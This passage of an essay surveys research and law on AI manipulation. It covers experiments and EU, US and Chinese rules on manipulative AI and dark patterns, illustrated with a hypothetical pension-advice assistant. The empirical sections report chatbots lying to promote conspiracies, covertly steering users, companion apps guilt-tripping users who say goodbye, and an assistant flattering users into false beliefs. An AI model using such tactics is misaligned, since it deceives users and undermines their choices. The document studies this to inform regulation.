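This result resembles DeepMind's, with losses in place of changed opinions, but the simpler assistant could easily have manipulated people too, even without a catalogue. It was also told to consider each person's personality and vulnerabilities before choosing how to reply, and it earned points for steering people to bad options. To measure the damage done by the method, the researchers would have needed an assistant that pushed the same bad products using only accurate statements.

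In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the model was free to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People found the model that promoted the conspiracy more informative than the one that debunked it. But when the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies.

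In this case the process and the outcome are connected, because it is hard to argue someone into a falsehood using only truths.

### Honest arguments can also steer people

Accuracy gives much less protection when the choice is between two reasonable options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined for which of two defensible approaches the agent would make the best honest case. The experts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's approach 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

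Neither option was worse, so nobody ended up with a worse one. Whether the experts suffered process harm depends on the account of manipulation. Susser and colleagues would presumably say they did, since the lean was hidden. On Noggle's 1996 account, an honest case for a defensible method needn't lead anyone astray. A defender of the autonomy condition might point out that the experts would have defended the opposite method just as readily if the coin had landed the other way, which casts doubt on how much control they had.

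Information itself may account for most of the persuasion in these conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than people including professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and length. If the quantity of relevant information is what persuades people, it is less surprising that adding guilt trips has little effect.

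The sharpest contrast comes from a field experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

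The covert chatbot, which most people would call manipulative, had hardly any effect, while the open method had a large one. Someone who judges by process will still object to how the covert chatbot treated everyone who used it, including the great majority whose views did not change. But if manipulation requires harm to interests, there is little to object to in either method, unless the new opinions were bad for the people who held them.

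People may have heard very little of the covert chatbot's case, because it had to wait for the subject to come up and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. We therefore can't conclude that secrecy makes an argument weaker. A fair test of secrecy would give both groups the same arguments, the same number of times. People bring up pensions and purchases when they want advice, so those topics may also differ from politics.

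### Companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots do when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion answered with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for going or hinting at something the user would miss.

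Experiments with 3,300 American adults then tested such replies. The tactics increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect.

This is unusually good evidence of damage to someone's control over a choice, because the person had just said they wanted to leave, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what they wanted. Not everyone who stayed had lost control, since a person who sends three more messages to complain about a guilt trip may be staying deliberately. But if someone stays only because the chatbot hinted at a secret, the delay doesn't reflect any reason they had for talking to it.

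The experiment is much weaker evidence of harm to interests than of harm to autonomy. De Freitas and colleagues measured time, messages and words, and a few extra minutes do most people very little harm. The tactics might harm the company more than the customer, since people exposed to them were more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Nightly delays could add up to lost sleep or neglected friends, but an experiment with a single conversation can't show that.

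### Real conversations and how users rated them

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied both process and outcome in ordinary use, though they distinguished the two slightly differently. A conversation has *disempowerment potential* if it could lead someone to a false picture of reality, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. The disempowerment is *actualized* if there are signs that this happened, such as a user acting on a delusion or regretting a message Claude wrote.

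Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations. Signs that users had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with the user and rarely by outright fabrication. Users often asked for the agreement and then built on it. Flattering agreement isn't among the eight tactics Akbulut and colleagues counted.

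The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave unusually high approval to conversations with disempowerment potential, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. Treating this low approval as evidence that people can tell when a chatbot has harmed them is partly circular, because Sharma and colleagues often identified those cases by the user's expressed regret, and people who regret a conversation seldom give it a thumbs up.

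The study involved real stakes, but it didn't assign users to conditions and had no comparison group. Someone who came to believe in a conspiracy with Claude's encouragement might have come to believe in it anyway, so we can't determine from the 720 conversations how much worse off Claude left those users.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet varied the method and the benefit independently and then followed people long enough to measure the outcomes. Such a study could be based on Ana's case. An independent team would first ask customers how they would trade money now against money later. It would then randomly assign each customer to one of two methods (accurate reasons or an invented deadline) and one of two products (the low-fee or the high-fee pension). A further group would get no advice.

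Suppose each of the four main groups contains 1,000 people who have Ana's weights and respond as customers did in the earlier invented test of changing the product.

| Method | Low-fee pension | High-fee pension |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reasons | 600 buy it and gain 108,000 in total | 330 buy it and lose 19,800 in total |
| Invented deadline | 600 buy it and gain 108,000 in total | 580 buy it and lose 34,800 in total |

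In this example, the deadline adds no damage when the product is good and 15,000 when it is bad. The process harm is the same in both cases because the assistant tells everyone the same lie. An experiment that tested only the good product would suggest that the lie is harmless, while one that tested only the bad product could not separate the harm of lying from the harm of selling a bad pension.

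The team would also need to follow up with customers a year later. It could ask them about regret and repeat the original questions about money now and later to see whether the weight they give each had changed. The team should use the method on some groups every week instead of once, because the worry about companions and advisers is mostly about repeated exposure.

Ethical constraints limit the stakes but needn't rule out the experiment. Participants could make real choices with bonus money, as they did in the DeepMind studies, and the researchers could reimburse any losses at the end.

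The sample size needed is a bigger obstacle, because real differences between methods may be closer to the few points in the policy studies than to the 25 points in the invented example. The team would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or 12,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a deceptive method raises sales of the bad product by 5 points more than sales of the good one. If only 37% came back after a year, as in the survey of Character.AI users, the team would have to recruit about 34,000.

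## Harm thresholds in laws against manipulative AI

Regulators can't run a year-long experiment with 12,500 people for every complaint about a chatbot, so legislators have to decide in advance which harms an authority must show and how sure it must be. The European Union's AI Act, whose bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, requires both damage to someone's decision-making and serious harm as a result, which is more than either harm-based view of manipulation requires.

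### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) covers both the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. It applies only if

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour;
- they do so by appreciably impairing that person's ability to make an informed decision;
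- the person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made; and
- that decision causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission explained these conditions in non-binding guidelines in February 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges on its website. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, such as Ana's invented deadline. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or weakness, and it needn't be hidden, since the Commission includes influences that people notice but can't resist. The law therefore doesn't follow Susser and colleagues in making hiddenness essential.

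To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, the risks and benefits of each, and possibly how the system is affecting her. The usual standard is an average member of the group the system targets, which the Commission takes from consumer law. But an authority can consider a particular person if the manipulation was tailored to her. This would matter for an assistant that had noticed Ana's habit of putting things off.

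If Ana lived in the EU, her cases would probably come out like this:

| Case | Deceptive technique | Impaired decision | Significant harm | Banned by Article 5(1)(a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, low-fee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline, high-fee | Yes | Yes | Depends on the size of the loss | Only if the loss is significant |
| Failed deadline | Yes | Not Ana's | None to Ana | Only if the trick was reasonably likely to harm other customers |
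| Open, high-fee | No | No | Depends on the size of the loss | No |

The deadline could still be unlawful even though it failed to fool Ana. According to the Commission, the distortion need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that the system can cause it. If most customers believed the deadline and lost a lot of money, Ana's alertness wouldn't protect the company. "Reasonably likely" works much like "typically" in Barnhill's definition, but it is less vague because the authority is judging a particular system rather than a kind of mental lapse.

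Unlike Barnhill, the Act does not require the manipulated person to be the one harmed. If a chatbot made a man so angry with a colleague that he injured her, her injury would count even if he was unharmed.

### Whether the company must intend anything

Law firms disagree about whether the word "purposefully" means that a company must intend to manipulate people. The text largely settles the question, because distortion can be an objective *or* an effect, so nobody has to intend it, and the clause on harm doesn't mention intention. "Purposefully" therefore describes only the technique.

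The Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" techniques to be those that are meant to undermine people's free choice, or objectively aim to, even if the system has that aim and the company does not. A system can pick up such techniques because human raters rewarded them, or from manipulative examples in its training data, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on this point. A budgeting assistant could therefore break the law by giving users a false deadline copied from old advertisements, even though Kenton and colleagues' definition would treat the false deadline as a mere error.

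The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. It makes a similar exception for a chatbot that sometimes makes things up, if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health. In effect, both exceptions depend on the company's precautions rather than its intentions. This reading strains the ordinary meaning of "purposefully", and the Court of Justice might not accept it.

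### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the broader wording to European Parliament amendments, and Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces a draft from the spring of that year.

| Version | Techniques | Distortion of behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
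| Proposal, 2021 | Subliminal | Intended | Physical or psychological, caused or likely |
| Draft, spring 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant, caused or likely |
| Final Act, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant, caused or reasonably likely |

The ban can now cover financial harm, but it no longer covers mild psychological harm. Under the 2021 wording, Ana's loss on the high-fee pension could not have counted, however large, because it was financial.

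*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change its wording on manipulation. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December, as Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

These bans were necessary partly because Article 5(1)(a) requires harm to both interests and autonomy. The European Commission concluded in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that the ban on manipulation doesn't cover such systems, because they don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude may suffer terribly even though nobody has impaired her decisions.

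The new bans do not require significant harm. Legislators judged the banned categories harmful enough to prohibit without proof of injury in each case. In principle, they could do the same for a particular manipulative tactic, such as a false deadline in the sale of financial products.

### Which harms count, and whether small ones add up

The main harms that the Commission counts are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Act doesn't define "significant", and the guidelines don't give a figure. An authority should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will not usually count as significant harm.

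Small harms to one person can add up. The Commission accepts that psychological harm may accumulate before anyone notices it, and that brief effects can become significant if they occur often. Suppose the high-fee pension costs Ana a net £200 a year for thirty years. Without discounting later losses, she loses £6,000, which a court might well call significant for someone on a low income.

It is much less clear that small harms to different people add up. The Commission considers the number of people relevant, but it also thinks the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". In the invented experiment, 580 customers each lost 60 because of the deadline, or 34,800 in total. A single customer who lost that much would clearly have suffered significant harm, but the same loss spread over 580 people probably falls below the threshold. If each victim must have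 suffered significant harm, it is hard to see why the number of victims matters, except perhaps when an authority sets the fine.

### Subliminal help to stop smoking

The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may make them feel ill and stressed for a while, but the Commission says the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the long-term benefits to their health outweigh the temporary discomfort.

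Benevolent manipulation, such as Ana's low-fee deadline, can therefore be lawful under Article 5, although other laws might forbid it. (EU consumer law, for instance, has no threshold of significant harm.)

The Commission also assumes that quitting smoking is good for the users, and its example doesn't mention whether they wanted to quit. A man who was content to smoke might reasonably object that the Commission had judged his welfare by its own standard. By contrast, the Commission requires explicit consent for the use of subliminal techniques in medical treatment.

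### What counts as lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't cover "lawful persuasion", even if it leads to a bad outcome. The Commission describes this as influence that is open about the system's objectives, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to evaluate it. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, and ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

Consent can also matter. The Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if the learners knew about them and freely agreed. This supports the common reaction to the version of Ana's story in which she asked the assistant to frighten her into signing.

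The Commission's account is somewhat circular. It explains material distortion partly as influence that goes beyond lawful persuasion, and lawful persuasion partly as influence that respects autonomy. Some influences also fit neither the Commission's description of lawful persuasion nor the conditions for illegality. For example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy chatbot hid its aim, so it doesn't match that description, but it would be hard to identify a significant harm that would make it illegal.

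### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm. But an authority doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide, because the Commission assumes that these people are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission also thinks that a risk of harm acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

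In one of its examples, an AI toy gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. In another, an algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are desperate for money. Being heavily in debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely man exploited by a chatbot would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and meet its condition about impaired decisions.

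### The case for a harm threshold

The best argument for the harm threshold is the size of the penalty. A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission thinks the bans should be read narrowly partly for that reason. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million, which would be out of proportion to a lie that left its customers better off. But an authority doesn't have to impose the maximum, so it could impose small fines for harmless lies.

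Free expression is another reason for caution, because novelists, campaigners and advertisers all influence people in ways that don't rely much on reasoning. When the European Union banned AI systems that make fake intimate images, it had to justify limiting free expression, and did so partly by pointing out how closely tailored the ban was. A ban on all manipulative influence would be much harder to defend that way.

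A harm threshold would make the law more certain only if it were a sum of money. As things stand, a company can easily check whether its deadline is false, but it has to guess whether a court would consider a loss of £6,000 significant.

### The case against it

Harm is difficult to prove because an authority has to connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and the behaviour to the harm. The Commission asks only for a plausible link, but it excludes harm from outside causes that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. If someone becomes depressed after a year with a companion app, it may be impossible to separate the app's contribution from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

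Harm thresholds can also miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. When a companion app manipulates a user who is saying goodbye, the few extra minutes it gains are unlikely to count as significant on any one evening. In its 2026 report, the European Commission considered that Article 5 already covers the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs, but it also marked these, along with AI companions, for further monitoring.

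The most serious objection is that autonomy has no protection of its own. The Commission gives the protection of "individual autonomy and well-being" as the purpose of the ban, but the ban doesn't help anyone whose autonomy suffers without further injury. Political manipulation shows the gap most clearly, since it seldom injures the people it targets, and the Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that may compound harm to individuals. Its 2026 report notes a significant number of political disinformation campaigns among recent AI incidents, only some of which Article 5 might cover. (Other EU laws deal with parts of the problem.)

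A separate, smaller fine for deliberate deception without serious injury would answer much of this objection while keeping penalties proportionate. It wouldn't resolve the concern about free expression, since politicians also deceive people.

### Enforcement so far

The rules for enforcing Article 5 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, and in May EU countries were still designating the authorities responsible. There seem to be no published decisions under Article 5(1)(a) yet.

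The best available evidence about how often the ban might apply is indirect. The Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 for its report, most of them from press coverage around the world. It studied about 30% of them more closely and found about two thirds of those, roughly 760 incidents, relevant enough to Article 5 to assess. But its examples of incidents that the article already covers are biometric identification and emotion recognition at work, not manipulation. AI scams might fall under the ban on manipulation, and the Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant financial harm" before judging whether the threshold is too high.

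### Texas, the EU's code of practice and China

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has a section on "manipulation of human behavior", in force since January 2026, that contains neither of the EU's harm conditions. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The section applies whatever method is used and whether or not anyone is harmed. It could apply to a chatbot that argued openly and honestly for shoplifting, but not to Ana's deadline, however much it harmed her.

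The bill that the Texas Legislature first considered had another section, on manipulation that circumvents informed decision-making, which would have barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. This section was the part of the bill closest to an autonomy condition. Legislators dropped it, though the state's general law on deceptive trade practices remains. The final act also rules out any reading that would adversely affect free speech, which might protect a chatbot that encourages shoplifting.

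Intent matters far more in Texas than in the EU. Suppose a companion chatbot learns by itself to encourage users' suicidal thoughts. Its developer didn't intend this, so the Texas section wouldn't apply. In the EU, the developer could be liable if it could have foreseen the risk and took no precautions.

In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the models behind such products. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models agree to assess, and defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Under this definition a change of belief can be enough, whereas Article 5 requires a decision. The definition also depends on the reach of the influence or the importance of its targets, rather than on injury to a particular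 person, so it suits political manipulation better. The Commission can't fine a company for declining to sign the code, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act's own rules on general-purpose models, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Under that wording, an authority wouldn't need to show significant harm, but it would have to decide which decisions are unreasonable. The low-fee deadline might still be lawful, because buying that pension was a reasonable decision for Ana.

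## Harm and impaired choice in laws against dark patterns

Article 5 of the AI Act probably permits the low-fee deadline, because Ana gained from it, but EU consumer law has banned that kind of lie since 2005. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time, to get an immediate decision. An authority doesn't have to show that Ana lost money, or even that she believed the claim.

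A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise have made. A common example is a countdown clock for an offer that never ends. Most laws against dark patterns require some sign that a design deceived people or impaired their choices, but not proof that it injured anyone. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a law firm's guide to the EU rules, argues for a stricter test that requires both some intent on the trader's part and a potentially negative outcome for the consumer, since otherwise all advertising would count. But a law can exempt ordinary advertising without mentioning outcomes, by banning only designs that mislead people or interfere with their decisions.

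### Material distortion in EU consumer law

The directive has a general test for practices that aren't on its list. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and honesty that people may reasonably expect of a trader, and if it materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer or is likely to. Material distortion means impairing someone's choice so that she takes a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. The AI Act borrowed this wording and gives it much the same meaning, but also requires significant harm.

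The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that even deciding to enter a shop is a transactional decision, so a misleading advertisement can be unfair to people who leave without buying anything.

The general test is therefore close to the autonomy condition, with one difference. Susser and colleagues think a person can be manipulated into a choice she would have made anyway, but under the directive, a trick that doesn't change anyone's decision, and isn't likely to, is unfair only if it is on the list.

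In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even the average consumer, defined as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The case concerned a lender that offered loans and unrelated insurance together. But the Court held that framing an offer this way isn't always unfair, so an authority that objects to a particular framing still has to show how the framing affected people's choices.

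### Online platforms and California's privacy law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't mention injury, or even a purchase. However, it adds little for shoppers, because it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. It also applies only to platforms that publish their users' material, which most chatbots don't do.

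California's privacy law has an explicit autonomy condition. It defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. Under the state's regulations, the designer's intent is relevant but not decisive, and a business that didn't intend this effect may still be using a dark pattern if it knows about the effect and leaves the interface unchanged.

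Officials need something they can observe to apply a definition like this, and the regulations provide it by requiring symmetry, which means the more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. In 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including requiring two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them. Officials could count those steps without knowing what visitors to Honda's website valued.

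### How far dark patterns change decisions

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of dark patterns in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They gave nearly 2,000 American adults a survey about privacy, then offered them a data protection plan that would be free for six months and cost a monthly fee after that. The participants believed the offer was real. Chance decided which version they saw:

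- The control group could simply accept or decline.
- The mild version recommended accepting and replaced "decline" with "other options". People who persisted had to state that they didn't want to protect their data, and then give a reason.
- The aggressive version also made people who refused sit through pages about identity theft, each with a timer, and ended with a confusingly worded question.

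The plan attracted 11.3% of the control group, 25.8% of people who saw the mild version and 41.9% of those who saw the aggressive one. Since the groups differed only by chance, about 14.5 people in every 100 accepted because of the mild design and about 30.6 because of the aggressive one. These are decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, which is what an authority has to show under the directive. (The figures don't settle a legal case, because the directive says that the average consumer test is not a statistical one. A company could argue that a design which sways 15 people in 100 leaves the average person unmoved.)

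Luguri and Strahilevitz offered some participants the plan at $2.99 a month and others at $8.99. Among people who saw dark patterns, the higher price made no significant difference to how many accepted. This is good evidence of impaired choice, since nearly everyone has a reason to care whether the same service costs three times as much. But it is not evidence of injury, because the researchers did not charge anyone.

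The aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but the mild ones did not, and less educated people were more susceptible to the mild ones than more educated people were. Complaints may therefore be a poor guide to which designs do the most harm.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best, while messages telling people to act now didn't increase purchases. If such messages generally don't increase purchases, an authority might lose a case against an invented deadline under the directive's general test, and would need to rely on the directive's list of banned practices.

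### The FTC's unfairness test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if

- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

Injury usually means lost money or damage to health, and emotional distress rarely counts. The FTC said in a 1980 policy statement that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The losses of the 580 customers in the invented pension experiment could therefore add up to a substantial injury in the US, though probably not under the AI Act.

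The condition about avoiding injury involves something like autonomy. Under its 1980 statement, the FTC normally expects people to protect themselves by choosing well, and steps in when a seller unreasonably creates or exploits an obstacle to free decisions. Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it in 2022 of using confusing button layouts that let players buy things by accident. The players lost money, and they could hardly avoid charges they didn't know they were incurring. The unfairness test thus requires harm to both interests and choice, as the AI Act does.

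Deception is easier to establish. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable people about something material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. Ana's low-fee deadline would count as deceptive but not as unfair, since she gained.

### What the FTC had to prove against Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over its Prime subscription. It alleged that the company had enrolled millions of people without their consent and had deliberately made it difficult to cancel, with a process that took four pages and six clicks.

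Besides unfairness, the FTC relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law about subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. It requires a seller to disclose the important terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a subscriber was worse off.

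In September 2025 a federal judge ruled before the trial that Amazon had broken this law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The judge needed little more than the order of the steps on the screen to establish this. Amazon settled a few days into the trial for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and admitted no wrongdoing.

Harm became relevant again when the parties decided who should get the money. Automatic refunds of up to $51 went to people who had signed up through the disputed screens and had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Someone who had watched films on Prime every week had seen the same screens but had presumably got something for her money. The parties used the sign-up process to decide which screens were at issue, and benefit use, as a rough proxy for welfare, to decide whom to repay first.

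### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every EU country. The European Parliament and the Council may still change it. According to its explanatory memorandum, the proposal keeps the directive's general test and its list of banned practices, so false deadlines would remain illegal.

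Article 10(1) would bar traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but that the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. It would cover a company that sells subscriptions through a chatbot, for example. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission itself brings.

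A new part of the annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports ten, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power but would like it to cover offline practices too.

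Sibony and colleagues also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This could matter for companion chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. An authority could argue that the guilt distorted users' decisions about whether to leave, without having to show that staying longer harmed anyone. For features that encourage compulsive use, however, Article 17 mostly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies will cite the switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation, and wants the text to rule out that defence.

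Supporters appeal to the harm that dark patterns cause, even though authorities wouldn't have to prove harm. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) calls for clear red lines and cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. This appeal to harm resembles Sunstein's argument for a general norm against manipulation.

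The technology industry's main complaint is that the proposal duplicates existing rules. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a press release from the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) says the proposal would add new rules and enforcers before authorities have consistently enforced the existing rules. Domínguez de Olazábal, who supports the bans, agrees that the overlap with the Digital Services Act needs clarifying.

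### Personalized pricing and the return of harm

Article 13 of the proposal, by contrast, does include harm. It would bar traders from using consumer profiles to set prices in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm", but only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) calls the proposal a softie's law and objects that companies could still charge everyone else more for looking rich.

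There is good reason to treat prices differently from interfaces. Someone who sees a personalized price usually knows what she would pay and can refuse, so her choice may not be impaired. Many personalized prices are also discounts. A test based on harm allows the discounts but not the surcharges, a distinction that a test based on impaired choice couldn't make.

The knowledge condition is harder to defend. Suppose a company's software charges people €20 a month instead of €12 when their messages suggest that they are desperate about debt. They pay an extra €96 a year, but the company may never have labelled any of them vulnerable. Under Article 13, traders needn't process additional data to find out whether customers are vulnerable, so the company has little reason to check. That clause also answers CCIA Europe's complaint that the proposal could force companies to monitor people for signs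 of vulnerability, at least for pricing.

### One subscription prompt under each test

Suppose Ana's budgeting assistant starts selling a paid plan. At the end of a conversation it shows her two buttons, a large one marked "Start my trial" and a small grey one marked "No, I'll stay bad with money". The terms appear above them in clear type: €1 for the first month and €12 a month after that, with cancellation in two clicks. Starting the trial also withdraws her earlier request that the company not sell her data. If she refuses, the assistant asks again after each of her next five conversations.

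The company finds that 260 of every 1,000 users subscribe, compared with 110 of every 1,000 who see the offer once with two plain buttons. Suppose 50 of the extra 150 are glad they joined, and the other 100 forget about the plan until they have paid €12 for nothing.

| Test | Must anyone be worse off? | Subscription prompt | Low-fee deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, general test | No | Probably unfair, if the average consumer would give in | Unfair, and on the list in any case |
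| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California's privacy law | No | Her consent to the sale of her data is void, but the subscription stands | Doesn't apply |
| FTC, unfairness | Yes | Probably lawful, because users could have avoided the charge | Lawful, because the customer gains |
| FTC, deception | No | Probably lawful, because the terms are true and clear | Unlawful |
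| US subscription law | No | Probably lawful | Doesn't apply |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | No | Banned, if the final list covers its repeated requests | Banned, as it is now |

The prompt does cause injury. With a million users, the 100 in every 1,000 who forget would lose €1.2 million in total, which the FTC could well call substantial. The prompt is not unfair under the FTC's test, however, because the company stated the price and made cancelling easy. EU authorities could still object that nagging and an insulting button changed 150 decisions in every 1,000, and the company could not defend itself by pointing to the 50 subscribers who are content.

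### What a list gains in proof and loses in coverage

An authority would need something like the company's own figures to win under the directive's general test, and would then have to argue about the average consumer. It could enforce a ban on repeated requests with only a record of the assistant asking again. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks existing law often prohibits dark patterns, and that they spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. The Amazon ruling supports her view, since the judge could decide from the order of the screens.

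A specific rule is also easier to avoid. The proposal would stop free trials from turning into paid subscriptions unless the customer actively agrees at the end. Christoph Busch, a law professor quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), likes the rule but points out that it covers only free trials, so a seller could avoid it by charging one euro. The assistant's offer does this. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the digital rules, but a court might decide that a cheap trial isn't a free one.

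Lists of banned practices can also be too broad. CCIA Europe warns that the ban on repeated requests could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication or check a security warning. An exception for security would solve this, though companies would then argue about what counts as security.

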